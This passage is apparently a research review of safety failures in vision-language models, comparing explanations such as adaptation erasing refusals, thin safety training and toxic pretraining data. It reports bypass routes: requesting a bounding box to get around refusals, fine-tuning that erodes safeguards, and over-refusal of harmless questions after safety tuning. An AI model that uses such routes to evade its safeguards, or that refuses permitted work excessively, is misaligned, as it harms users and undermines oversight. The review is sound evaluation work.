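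The attack success rate on text requests still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, averaged over two tests. It rose from 6.5% to 26.2% on SorryBench and from 10.9% to 58.1% on WildJailbreak, where many requests disguise their purpose. The average is weighted heavily toward WildJailbreak, so it reflects disguised requests much more than plain ones.

The damage was selective, as the model averaged 51.4% across seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and languages both before and after adaptation. Refusals of harmless XSTest questions fell from 68.0% to 19.6%. LLaMA-2 Chat was very cautious before adaptation, and some of the caution it lost was excessive.

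To locate the change, Lee and colleagues compared the activations of the original and adapted models on harmful questions, layer by layer. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated, was close to 1 in the earliest layers, about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14 and about 0.2 in the deepest ones. Earlier research had found that layers 6 to 14 matter most for declining harmful requests. The similarities alone don't single out those layers, since the deeper ones changed more.

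Freezing layers during training is a better test because it changes the suspected cause. Text attacks succeeded 58.6% of the time in this comparison when no layers were frozen. Freezing layers 6 to 14 lowered that to 41.3%, while freezing layers 0 to 5 gave 65.3% and freezing layers 15 to 31 gave 61.6%. Freezing weights therefore protects refusals only if they are the right weights. About two thirds of the loss still occurred with the "safety layers" frozen, so other layers must have contributed. The unfrozen model had scored 54.4% in the main comparison, which suggests that differences of a few points mean little.

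Freezing layers 6 to 14 hardly helped with images, lowering attack success on image-and-text tests from 97.3% to 91.5%. Lee and colleagues concluded that the backbone's safety knowledge was mostly about text, so preserving it would leave images largely uncovered. On this account, image attacks still succeed mainly because safety training was too thin, rather than because it was lost.

### How far the judge and the backbone limit the result

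Lee and colleagues filtered the training data with Llama Guard 3, treated what passed as safe, and scored the answers with the same classifier. Harm that the classifier can't recognise would therefore stay in the "safe" data and go uncounted in the answers.

The scores on image-and-text tests are harder to trust. The adapted model's attack success rate on them was 96.2%, but this can't show whether adaptation reduced safety, because LLaMA-2 Chat can't take images and so has no score to compare. Llama Guard 3 also judges answers without the image, and in Hu and colleagues' check it flagged none of the 100 unsafe answers. In Lee and colleagues' tests, it flagged 96.0% of answers on SIUO, where harmless images and harmless text are dangerous in combination. The rates drop close to zero after safety tuning, so the classifier clearly passes refusals. It is unclear whether it can tell harmful answers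 from harmless ones that aren't refusals, because Lee and colleagues did not check its verdicts against human ones.

When the experiment was repeated with Vicuna as the backbone, text attack success rose from 11.6% to 58.7%, which rules out a quirk of Meta's safety tuning as the explanation. This doesn't extend the result very far, because Vicuna v1.5 and Tulu-2, the study's third language model, are both fine-tuned from LLaMA-2. The study also reports text attack success for several finished VLMs, including Phi-3-Vision (85.5%) and MiniCPM-V-2.6 (56.1%), but not for their backbones, so those figures can't show that safety training was lost.

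The Vicuna result also conflicts with Zong and colleagues' findings about what kind of change took place. In Lee and colleagues' version, refusals of safe XSTest questions barely moved, from 27.3% to 25.3%, while compliance with harmful requests rose sharply. That looks like a weaker ability to tell harmful requests from safe ones, not a higher threshold for refusing. Zong and colleagues had measured a fall from 26.0% to 8.8% on the same questions. The two teams scored refusals differently, and Lee and colleagues describe their own method as keyword matching in one place and as a check by GPT-4 in another. The nature of the loss remains open even for this much-studied pair until someone scores both models on matched harmful and harmless requests with the same judge.

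### Putting safety examples back

Zong and colleagues then built VLGuard, a set of 2,000 training images, about half of them harmful. Each harmful image comes with one instruction and a refusal that gives a reason, while each harmless image comes with two instructions, one that the model should answer and one that it should decline. GPT-4 with vision wrote the text for the set's instruction-and-answer pairs, which number about 3,000.

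They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on these together with 5,000 ordinary examples, which took under an hour on two GPUs. On VLGuard's own test set, the share of harmful instructions that the model answered fell from 87.5% to 0.9% for harmless images and from 72.6% to 0.2% for harmful ones. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, which makes the near-perfect scores less surprising. The results on XSTest, which has no images, are more persuasive. The model answered 6.0% of unsafe requests and 80.8% of safe ones. This gives a $d'$ of about 2.4, compared with 1.95 for the original backbone, so the model had become better at distinguishing safe requests from unsafe ones as well as more cautious.

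Lee and colleagues mixed VLGuard into visual instruction tuning for the multitask version and trained on it afterwards for the sequential version. For preference tuning they switched to Tulu-2, because Meta had already preference-tuned LLaMA-2 Chat and had not published the details. They trained one Tulu-2 version on text-only preferences and the other on preferences about images and text. All figures in the table are percentages.

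| Model and safety tuning | Text attack success | Image-and-text attack success | Safe questions refused | Accuracy on image questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 Chat, before adaptation | 10.4 | – | 68.0 | – |
| LLaMA-2 VLM, none | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 | 64.3 |
| LLaMA-2 VLM, multitask | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 | 64.1 |
| LLaMA-2 VLM, sequential | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 | 42.3 |
| Tulu-2 VLM, none | 64.7 | 95.4 | 14.4 | 65.3 |
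| Tulu-2 VLM, text preferences | 40.9 | 90.8 | 18.8 | 63.4 |
| Tulu-2 VLM, image-and-text preferences | 19.5 | 14.0 | 42.0 | 61.3 |

The multitask row is the most relevant to the thin-coverage claim, because safety examples with images almost eliminated failures on the image tests but left most of the text failures. When Zong and colleagues instead mixed VLGuard into the original training, their 7B model answered only 4.0% of unsafe XSTest requests. The choice of test probably explains much of the disagreement, since Lee and colleagues' average draws heavily on disguised requests.

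Sequential tuning fixed the failures on both kinds of test, but the LLaMA-2 Chat model then refused 73.2% of safe questions. This was only a little above LLaMA-2 Chat's original 68.0%, but the equivalent Vicuna model refused 92.8%, up from 27.3% for its backbone. Much of this over-refusal may come from the training data, because Lee and colleagues used VLGuard alone at this stage. Zong and colleagues had found that LLaVA-1.5 refuses 58.4% of safe questions when tuned on VLGuard alone, but 19.2% when 5,000 ordinary examples are added. Average accuracy also fell, but nearly all of the drop came from MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, where the score went from 61.2 to 2.0.

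Lee and colleagues' preferred remedy was to merge two finished models by averaging their weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{safe}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{chat}}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the sequentially tuned model and $\theta_{\text{chat}}$ is the adapted model after extra training on conversations about images. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the merged model had attack success rates of 0.3% on text and 0.7% on images, and an accuracy of 61.6%. The method was less successful on Vicuna, where it cut refusals of safe questions from 92.8% to 31.1% but accuracy reached only 49.4%, compared with 61.1% before any safety tuning.

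Averaging the visually trained model with the safety-tuned one produced a merged model that was nearly as good at each task as the specialist. Lee and colleagues argue that the multitask model did badly because visual training and safety tuning pull a model in different directions. Whatever makes the two kinds of training interfere, the merged model's results show that a single set of weights can do both tasks nearly as well as the specialists.

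### A VLM with nothing to overwrite

Erasure does not easily explain InstructBLIP's results. Its developers froze the language model and trained only the module connecting it to the image encoder, so visual instruction tuning could not have overwritten the language model's weights. Yet in Zong and colleagues' survey of ten VLMs, InstructBLIP-7B failed to refuse about 92% of harmful instructions about harmless images, and about the same share of harmful images. LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose language model did change during tuning, refused slightly more of the harmful instructions and many more of the harmful images.

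Some of those failures may be due to incompetence. *From Meme to Threat* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2025) excluded InstructBLIP from its tests of hateful writing because the model tended not to follow the instructions. Keyword matching counts a muddled reply as compliance. Still, a rate above 90% suggests that an untouched backbone's refusals don't automatically extend to pictures. Its safety tuning may never have covered pictures, or pictures may disturb a safeguard that would otherwise apply. Results from InstructBLIP alone can't distinguish these explanations.

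### Refusing in words and complying with a box

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, October 2026) separates them more cleanly by changing only the type of output requested. Many VLMs can answer with a point or a bounding box, the coordinates of a rectangle around something in the picture. Software agents use these boxes to decide where to click, and robots use them to decide what to pick up. The researchers assembled 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. The requests in each pair share a picture and a purpose, but one asks for an answer in words and the other for a location.

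In one example, the model was given a picture of a room and asked which area someone could use to inject drugs without the staff noticing. It refused when asked to answer in words, with a warning that this would be illegal and dangerous, but it returned a bounding box when asked for one.

The pairs come from three older benchmarks. In the 659 pairs from VLSU, a harmless picture serves a harmful purpose. The 14,578 from BBQ-V invite a stereotype about someone in the picture, and the 164 from Asimov-2.0 are about physical danger from robots. The table gives the percentage of requests each model refused, by test and form of answer. "Location" means a point or a box.

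| Test and form | Qwen3-VL-8B | VisionReasoner-7B | Molmo2-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (closed) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSU, words | 78.0 | 41.0 | 45.3 | 93.6 | 56.8 |
| VLSU, location | 9.7 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 74.1 | 7.7 |
| BBQ-V, words | 88.8 | 86.1 | 42.3 | 88.9 | 73.4 |
| BBQ-V, location | 15.0 | 0.6 | 21.8 | 40.9 | 5.3 |
| Asimov-2.0, words | 45.7 | 20.1 | 39.6 | 86.0 | 27.4 |
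| Asimov-2.0, location | 4.9 | 3.0 | 12.2 | 39.6 | 3.7 |

Averaged over the five models, refusal rates were lower for requests for locations, by 44 percentage points on VLSU, 59 on BBQ-V and 31 on Asimov-2.0. The model weights and the picture are the same for both requests in a pair. A general loss of safety behaviour, or a picture that disrupted it, would lower both refusal rates, so neither explains why the same model refuses one form of a request and complies with the other.

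The judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, counted an empty result or a box around something irrelevant as a refusal, so models that failed to find the target looked safe. This makes the gap smaller than it would otherwise be. The box format could also widen the gap, because a model can't use a box to say that a picture gives no evidence about who uses drugs, as it could in words. Shayegani and colleagues tested this by telling models that they could return dummy coordinates as a refusal. Qwen3-VL-8B then refused 39.5% of VLSU location requests, up from 9.7%, but its refusals on BBQ-V fell from 15.0% to 11.8%. The instruction also made it refuse 43.7% of harmless VLSU questions in words, where before it had refused none. The lack of a way to refuse therefore explains at most part of the gap.

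VisionReasoner-7B writes out its reasoning before it answers. On BBQ-V, its reasoning favored refusal for 64.5% of the location requests, yet it supplied a location for more than 99% of them. Written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to what produced an answer, but here it at least shows that the model could generate an objection and a location in the same reply.

Shayegani and colleagues then trained versions of Qwen3-VL-8B that differed only in their safety examples. One version had safety examples only in words, including 20 refusals. It became better at refusing VLSU and Asimov-2.0 requests made in words, but it refused 1.8%, 0.0% and 3.0% of location requests on the three tests, less than before this training. Another version had safety examples only in location form, including 100 refusals. It refused between 71.3% and 94.2% of location requests and also improved on requests made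 in words.

The comparison isn't perfectly even, because one version trained on 20 refusals and the other on 100. Shayegani and colleagues reply that 20 were enough to change answers in words. Both versions also trained on 1,548 ordinary location requests, all of which the model was supposed to answer. In the words-only version nothing offset this training, which probably explains why its refusals fell below the starting point. If so, this experiment about coverage also contains a small case of the erasure claim, since training that rewarded only compliance in one form weakened refusal in that form.

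The form of a request seems to matter more than its subject. Zong and colleagues removed all privacy examples from a 500-image sample of VLGuard, and the model tuned on it still declined every harmful privacy image in their test. Refusals spread to a new topic within a familiar format, but not from words to boxes.

### Recognising a hateful meme and writing a joke about it

The study by Ma and colleagues allows a different comparison, between what a model can explain about a hateful meme and what it will write based on one. They collected 39 hateful memes, most of them from the Anti-Defamation League's database of hate symbols, and asked seven open VLMs questions about them. Three of the researchers rated each of the 12,775 answers from 1 to 5 for how informative and how sound it was. They then asked four of the models to write hate speech, a joke or a slogan based on each meme, 100 times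 per task.

The four models scored about equally well on understanding the memes, averaging 3.8 to 3.9 for information and 4.0 to 4.1 for soundness. Their refusal rates for hate speech requests varied much more, at 5% for LLaVA 7B and 27% for LLaVA 13B, and 11% and 28% for the two sizes of ShareGPT4V. Better recognition therefore can't explain why the larger models refused more. They may have inherited the difference from their Vicuna backbones, since Vicuna-13B also refused more unsafe text requests than Vicuna-7B in Zong and colleagues' tests. If so, some of the backbones' safety training survived adaptation.

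None of the four models refused to write a joke or a slogan. They sometimes refused when a request contained the words "hate speech", but not when a hateful picture came with an innocent-sounding request. People who hold the thin-coverage view would expect this from models that learned to refuse from text alone.

However, a refusal rate of zero is less damning than it sounds, because a joke based on a hateful meme need not be hateful. An automated toxicity score put only about 10% of the jokes and slogans above the usual cut-off, compared with about 40% of the hate speech. The score is based only on text, though, so it would miss a joke whose cruelty depends on the picture. The recognition scores may also overstate how well the models recognise hateful pictures, because some questions gave the answer away, for instance by asking which community the picture negatively stereotypes. When models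 had to interpret the pictures themselves, they sometimes described an antisemitic caricature as playful humour. Even broad safety training would not lead a model to refuse to write a joke about a picture it doesn't recognise as hateful.

### What a successful repair can prove

Safety tuning on images worked for Zong and colleagues, and refusals in location form worked for Shayegani and colleagues. All four explanations for the harm predict these results, so the results don't favour missing examples over the other three. Training a model to decline harmful image-and-text requests would make it decline more of them even if toxic captions had made it harmful, or if pictures had pushed its activations away from the region where refusal works.

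Mixing VLGuard into the original training shows that LLaVA-1.5 would have refused almost all of the VLGuard test requests if its developers had included 2,000 more images. Leaving those images out was a cause of the model's compliance in that limited sense, which may be the only sense that matters to a developer deciding what to do next. The result does not explain why a model trained without them complied.

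Failed repairs are more informative. Refusals in words didn't help with boxes, which is evidence against a general shortage of refusals being the problem. Freezing layers 6 to 14 helped with images less than it should have if lost text safeguards were the main reason for failures on images.

The small amount of data needed for successful repairs also counts against a literal reading of "erased". Zong and colleagues found that even a small part of VLGuard improved refusals of plain harmful requests, and 20 examples were enough to change Qwen3-VL-8B's answers in words. Models that had lost all trace of the behaviour would presumably need more. Defenders of the erasure claim can answer that a model with broad knowledge of what is harmful relearns to refuse quickly, whether or not the behaviour was erased. They can also point out that their case rests on the comparison with the backbone and on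 the frozen layers, which both test the suspected cause directly, rather than on repair.

### Whether results from older models still hold

Most of the evidence for erasure comes from LLaVA-1.5 and similar models. Lee and colleagues adapted a language model with the LLaVA-1.5 recipe in about six hours on four GPUs, and when Zong and colleagues released VLGuard in 2024, they knew of no other public set of image safety examples. Current developers train for far longer and keep text in the training mixture. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities? (2026)* reports that one Qwen2.5-VL and three Qwen3-VL models refused between 85.6% and 97.8% of harmful text requests. These rates are hard to reconcile with a large loss of refusals, but without scores for the underlying language models, they don't rule out a modest one. The original erasure claim doesn't apply to natively multimodal models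 such as Gemma 4.

Those who hold this view can reasonably reply that they predicted the improvement. Pantazopoulos and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers should build safety into every stage of training, or at least the last one. If developers have since done so, the reply goes, better refusal rates confirm their view. But this is the argument from repair again, and developers disclose too little about their safety tuning to show that it caused the improvement.

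The claim that safety training is too thin has held up better than the claim that it is lost. Qwen3-VL-8B belongs to a model family that reliably refuses harmful requests in text, yet it returned boxes for most of the harmful requests that Shayegani and colleagues sent it. But the thin-coverage claim can become too easy to defend, because after any failure someone can say that the training must have lacked examples of that kind. The evidence for it is stronger when researchers state in advance which examples are missing, add only those, and check that other safety examples don't have the same effect.

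The older remedy may also be a poor fit for newer models. Shayegani and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Rong and colleagues, who tuned a reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B on VLGuard. Its refusal rate on MOSSBench, a set of harmless image-and-text requests that look alarming, rose from 21% to 95%. Shayegani and colleagues tuned the standard version on a mixture of 120 refusals and 1,400 answered harmless requests, which raised its refusal rate from 15.3% to 24.7%. Without the harmless requests, the rate rose to 91.3%.

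## The view that harm comes from pretraining data

The strongest version of the pretraining view is that a model acquires its capacity for harm in pretraining and that safety tuning, which uses far less data, only suppresses it. On this view, the harmful knowledge stays in the weights, so the behaviour can return when something such as further training or an unfamiliar kind of input weakens the suppression. Maini, Goyal and colleagues write in *Safety Pretraining* (2025) that "alignment is not unlearning", where unlearning means training intended to delete knowledge.

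Few dispute that a model's ability to produce harmful outputs comes from pretraining, but there is disagreement about whether the harmful part of the data matters. A model can learn to fake a sick note from genuine ones, without any toxic text, and a filter for harmful content would leave those notes in place. But it probably needs to have read some ethnic insults to produce them fluently.

### What auditors found in three kinds of data

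The pretraining data of an adapted VLM consists of three collections, and toxic material could have a different effect in each. The backbone's text supplies all the model's language, including its insults. The vision encoder is usually trained separately on image-text pairs. CLIP, the OpenAI encoder that LLaVA-1.5 uses, learned to score a picture as more similar to its own caption than to another picture's caption. Such an encoder produces vectors rather than words, so it can't contribute an insult, but it affects which pictures the backbone treats as alike. The third collection is the captions that train the projector. If developers keep the backbone frozen at that stage, toxic captions can't teach it new words and can only change which of its existing words it produces in response to a picture.

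Developers have long filtered text datasets, though crudely. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones et al., 2024) describes the usual methods. C4's developers dropped every page from this early web collection that contained a word from a list of obscenities. The developers of FineWeb and the Llama 3 data blocked web addresses, which removes pornography but leaves most other offensive text. Blocking pornography also removes some writing by or about LGBTQ+ people and some text in African American English.

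Pretraining data from outside the modern web can also contain harmful material. Arnett and colleagues had a language model rate two million passages from out-of-copyright books and newspapers, mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries, for four kinds of discrimination and for violence. For each kind of discrimination, generally fewer than 5% of passages scored above zero. Between 0% and 3% of texts received the most severe rating, depending on the collection. These figures are rough because the researchers had only 15 human-labelled passages to check the ratings against.

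The best-known audits of image-text pairs examine datasets from LAION, a non-profit that published lists of links to web images with their captions. The largest, LAION-5B, has 5.85 billion pairs. In 2021, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe examined the smaller LAION-400M and found pornography, misogyny and racist stereotypes. Birhane and colleagues later compared two LAION datasets and found a higher rate of hateful text in the larger one. In 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B included links to images of child sexual abuse, and LAION withdrew the dataset. None of these audits covers the training data of CLIP, the image encoder in LLaVA-1.5, because OpenAI has not published that data.

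LLaVA's projector was trained on 558,000 public image-caption pairs. Kanjula, Guthikonda and colleagues (2025) checked all of them with automatic filters in *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets*. LlavaGuard, a safety classifier for images, flagged 7,600 pictures, and a language model that read its written reasons upheld 7,111 of those flags. A text classifier flagged 892 captions. The researchers removed every pair with an upheld image flag or a flagged caption, a total of 7,531 pairs (1.3% of the dataset).

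These totals imply that both the picture and the caption were flagged in only 472 pairs, and only the picture in another 6,639. Training rewards the model for producing the caption, so most of the removed pairs taught it to describe an unsafe picture in inoffensive words. That seems unlikely to make a model hateful. However, the text classifier may have missed some unpleasant captions, and the researchers left human review to future work.

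The main objection to the pretraining view is that all of these audits show only that toxic data was present, not that it caused a given output. When a VLM insults the family at the market, the insult could come from a hateful caption or from any of many web pages. It could also be a new combination of words and stereotypes that appeared separately in the training data. Measuring how much the toxic data matters requires an experiment that changes the training data.

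### Two versions of Maya

In *Maya*, Alam, Kanjula and colleagues (2024) adapted the language model Aya-23 8B into a VLM using a version of LLaVA's recipe, with the captions translated to cover eight languages. They trained one version on all the pairs and another on the cleaned set, which omits the 7,531 pairs, and then gave both the same instruction tuning.

The team didn't measure toxicity. They compared the two versions on a benchmark of ordinary questions about pictures in ten languages, and the scores were "exactly the same". They attributed this to the benchmark, which doesn't take toxic content into account. Even if the removed pairs had no effect, it would be surprising for two separately trained models to tie exactly in ten languages, so there may also be a reporting error. The team's second paper, *Behind Maya* (2025), reports results for only one version and doesn't measure toxicity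 either.

A proper test of the two versions might still find little difference, since the cleaned captions were used to train only the projector. Both versions' backbones were trained on the same text, from which the model would have learned most of its insults. Adaptation data can't be the only cause of harmful outputs, since Lee and colleagues found that refusals dropped sharply even after they had filtered it.

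### Which models write toxic captions

An older study, *ToViLaG* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2023), compared finished models instead of retraining them. It gave captioning models 21,559 pornographic, violent or bloody pictures and collected ten captions for each. It then counted the pictures for which Perspective API, an automatic scorer of toxic text, rated at least one caption as toxic.

Three models trained on small, carefully made datasets did so for between 0.7% and 3.4% of pictures. For models trained on larger, noisier web data, the rate ranged from 11.6% for GIT to 40.4% for BLIP-2, with the original LLaVA at 29.3%. Wang and colleagues suggested that training data and architecture both contributed. The comparison can't separate their effects, because the models also differed in size and in the pretrained parts they were built from.

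The measure can also give a worse score to a model that recognises a pornographic picture and describes it plainly than to one that fails to recognise it. In their examples, the researchers marked the word "naked" as toxic, although it accurately describes much of what the pictures showed. Larger models wrote more toxic captions than smaller ones of the same type, which Wang and colleagues attributed to a greater capacity to remember harmful material, but better recognition of the pictures could have produced the same trend.

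Comparing two versions of BLIP-2 is more informative because they share their pretraining. BLIP-2 wrote toxic captions for 40.4% of pictures, and a version fine-tuned on COCO, a clean set of captions, did so for 37.6%. On this measure, fine-tuning on clean data reversed very little of the effect of earlier training.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned several models on data in which 1% to 10% of the picture-caption pairs were toxic. The toxic data caused toxic output, though some models, including GIT, changed little. The effect was stronger when both picture and caption were toxic than when only one was, presumably because such pairs link the two. Because the toxic data was added in fine-tuning, the result is weak evidence about the effect of the same material scattered through pretraining data.

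### Weights that respond to unsafe pictures

If unsafe training material left its mark on the encoder, researchers might be able to find the weights involved. D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues, in *Safe Vision-Language Models via Unsafe Weights Manipulation*, presented at the computer vision conference WACV, tried this on CLIP and similar models. They used sets of four items: a safe picture, its caption, and an unsafe version of each. For every weight in the layers they examined, they estimated how much signal passed through it for unsafe and for safe material, and took the ratio:

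$$\Phi = \frac{\Phi^{\text{unsafe}}}{\Phi^{\text{safe}}}$$

A weight with a high ratio matters more for unsafe material. The researchers then reversed the sign of a small set of the highest-ranking weights, without retraining.

Given an unsafe picture and a choice between the safe and unsafe captions, the original CLIP preferred the safe one 7.6% of the time, and the edited version 20.5%. A good matching model should have a low rate on this test, because the unsafe caption was the accurate one. The editing also lowered average accuracy on 17 image-recognition tests from 72.7% to 61.3%, so the "unsafe" weights evidently matter a lot for ordinary image recognition too.

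D'Incà and colleagues then put the edited encoder into LLaVA-1.5-13B and had it caption unsafe pictures. The share of captions that a language-model judge classified as unsafe fell from 31.7% to 21.9%. Replacing the encoder with Safe-CLIP, a version of CLIP that other researchers had tuned for safety, lowered the share to 8.0%, and editing Safe-CLIP lowered it to 3.5%. The captions matched reference descriptions about as well as before.

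Changing the encoder alone removes most of the unsafe captions, so the encoder contributes to them. This doesn't show that its contribution comes from toxic training data, because any change that hid a picture's contents from the backbone would make the captions milder. D'Incà and colleagues also did not trace the weights to particular training examples. Hiding a picture's contents would cause problems outside captioning as well, because a VLM that can't make out the charcoal grill can't warn the camper about it.

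### Filtering the text before training

The most direct evidence comes from text models, which researchers can train from scratch at a modest size. Maini and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the same web text, in which classifiers had rated each passage from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). They then gave every model the same instruction tuning, which included refusals, and fine-tuned it on GSM8K, a harmless set of school mathematics problems. They sent the models harmful requests at each stage.

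After safety tuning, all the models had low attack success rates. After later training on mathematics, the rate for the model with ordinary pretraining nearly quadrupled, to 38.8%. The table shows the rate after the mathematics training for each successive change to the pretraining data.

| Pretraining data | Attack success after mathematics (%) |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8 |
| Only passages rated 0 | 43.8 |
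| With harmful passages rewritten as explanations of the harm | 33.6 |
| With dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1 |
| With educational texts on why things are harmful | 20.0 |
| With tags that mark harmful passages | 8.4 |

Only the second row tests cleaning pretraining data alone, and there the rate rose. The fall from 38.8% to 8.4%, which people often quote as evidence for cleaning, doesn't isolate its effect. Maini and colleagues attribute the rise to the model never having seen unsafe text and so not learning how to respond to it. That may be right, although later tuning did show these models harmful requests paired with refusals. Whatever the reason for the rise, anyone who blames harmful text for harmful answers would have expected a fall.

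The later rows add material, much of which amounts to safety training. The refusal dialogues resemble those developers use in ordinary safety tuning, but there are more of them and they come earlier in training. Someone who thinks safety tuning is insufficient could fairly cite the improvement as support.

The tagging results are better evidence that early training has a special role. When Maini and colleagues inserted the tags during pretraining, attack success after the mathematics training was about 8%. It was about 30% when they used tags only in the later instruction tuning. However, the model saw far more tagged text in pretraining, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

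O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered pretraining data by the knowledge it contained instead of its tone. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on biology that could have dangerous uses. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.4% of the main pretraining documents, many of them harmless. A less strict version used a classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents.

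The filtered models did much worse on a multiple-choice test of this knowledge and no worse on unrelated tests. To find out whether the knowledge was missing or suppressed, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on text about the subject. If the knowledge had still been in the weights, a little of this training should have restored it. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Filtering therefore comes close to removing specialist knowledge, while safety tuning seems closer to suppressing it.

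The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. This limit probably matters for VLMs, since a user can supply the missing facts in a photograph of a page.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about filtering. O'Brien and colleagues tested what models knew and gave them no formal instruction tuning, so their main result doesn't measure willingness to refuse. Maini and colleagues did test willingness. Casper, O'Brien and others make a similar distinction in a later review of the evidence, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). They conclude that filtering out whole fields of science can build lasting safeguards, while filtering for simpler tendencies such as toxicity or compliance does not. This is probably because a model can't reconstruct a body of laboratory results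 from general text, but needs very little to be rude or to do as a user asks. Even for knowledge, results are mixed. The review cites a test on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight language model, in which filtering was ineffective.

### The nearest experiment with images

No published experiment seems to do for a text-producing VLM what these two did for language models. Cost is one obstacle. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025), a paper on making CLIP safer, notes that filtering before training means retraining at large scale. Casper and colleagues list extending data filtering to other modalities among the field's open problems.

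The closest equivalent is a study of text-to-image models. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator repeatedly, varying the proportion of unsafe images in its data. They then gave each version 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 that sought unsafe images. The table shows the four versions trained on about eight million images.

| Unsafe training images (%) | Unsafe outputs, all prompts (%) | Harmless prompts (%) | Unsafe prompts (%) |
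|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.6 | 1.2 | 18.3 |
| 1.2 | 20.6 | 0.9 | 22.8 |
| 5.0 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 28.2 |
| 9.6 | 26.4 | 0.5 | 29.2 |

Only the data changed between these versions, so the rise is good evidence that unsafe training data causes unsafe output. Four safety classifiers showed the same pattern. The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, a version trained on one million images gave unsafe outputs 26.2% of the time, compared with 20.6% for a version trained on eight million.

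In the first row, the model was trained without any image that the filter had flagged, yet it still produced unsafe pictures for 18.3% of the unsafe prompts. Friedrich and colleagues suspected that the filter had missed some unsafe images, so they rebuilt the clean set from images that all four classifiers passed. The overall rate fell only from 16.6% to 13.6%. They concluded that the model can combine safe parts into unsafe pictures. For example, a model that has learned knives and people separately may be able to depict a stabbing without having seen one.

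The results also varied by type of harm. Nudity and sexual content rose with the share of unsafe training images, but hate and self-harm showed no clear relation to it, perhaps because they depend more on what a scene means than on what any object in it looks like. Most of the harmful outputs that worry VLM researchers, such as a cruel joke about a meme or unsafe advice about a grill, also depend more on meaning.

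These results apply to VLMs only by analogy. The image generator had no safety tuning and could not refuse prompts, so the experiment measures what it was able to generate. In a VLM, the ability to produce harmful text comes mainly from the backbone, and removing unsafe images from the training data would not change it. On harmless prompts, unsafe training images made no measurable difference, which is evidence against the idea that contaminated data makes a model produce harmful outputs unprompted.

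### Narrow fine-tuning of a finished VLM

Training a released model a little further provides a different kind of evidence. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (February 2026), Gulati and Raval fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, an older and smaller Gemma, on 1,500 questions about photographs of faces, paired with racially stereotyped answers. They tested it on 250 everyday questions about other pictures and 150 text-only prompts on general subjects. A language-model judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how harmful or hostile it was, and they kept the worst of three answers to each question.

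On the picture questions, the original model averaged 1.37 and the fine-tuned model averaged 70.71. The fine-tuned model averaged 41.19 on the text-only prompts. The version whose fine-tuning adjusted the fewest parameters scored 39.12 with pictures and 1.19 without, so testing it on text alone would have revealed almost nothing wrong.

Gulati and Raval suggest that text-only tests underestimate the damage to a VLM. The tests clearly did in this case, but the text-only and picture prompts contained different questions, and every fine-tuning example had included a picture. The picture questions may have been closer to what the model had just learned. They also report that replacing 90% of the harmful examples with harmless ones still gave a score of 39.12. The version with the fewest adjusted parameters has the same score and margin of error, so one of the two results may be a copying mistake.

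People who hold the pretraining view can explain this result by arguing that 1,500 answers about faces are too few to teach a model to be hostile about unrelated subjects, so the model must already have been capable of most of the hostility, and the fine-tuning only made the model use it. In support of this, Gulati and Raval found that ten directions in the model's activations accounted for 60% to 70% of the variation in its harmful answers, which suggests that the fine-tuning may have adjusted only a few existing features. However, they computed this only for the fine-tuned model. Without the same figure for harmless answers from the original model, it isn't clear that harmful answers vary along fewer directions than ordinary ones.

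Further tuning on harmless answers reduced the damage substantially but didn't eliminate it, even though the harmful behaviour was learned after the good behaviour, the reverse of the usual account. Persistence alone therefore doesn't show that a behaviour came from pretraining.

### Why fragile safety doesn't settle the matter

Results like these are the main evidence for suppression. GSM8K contains no instructions for doing harm, so a model that complies with harmful requests after training on it must already have had the ability. O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier study by Jain and others, who described fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that the model retains.

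But people who blame weak safety tuning would expect the same result. If a model learned to refuse from a small number of examples, further training on anything else may easily weaken that behavior. The two accounts agree that the ability survives and that the refusals are fragile. They differ on whether harmful pretraining data made the refusals fragile, which can't be determined just by observing that they fail.

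When a model's safeguards fail easily, its pretraining data explains what harmful outputs it can produce, and the weak safeguards explain why it produces them. Removing the harmful data or strengthening the safeguards would each prevent those outputs, so the outputs alone don't show which was at fault. O'Brien and colleagues removed some of the harmful data. Most of what Maini and colleagues added to their data strengthened the model's safeguards during pretraining.

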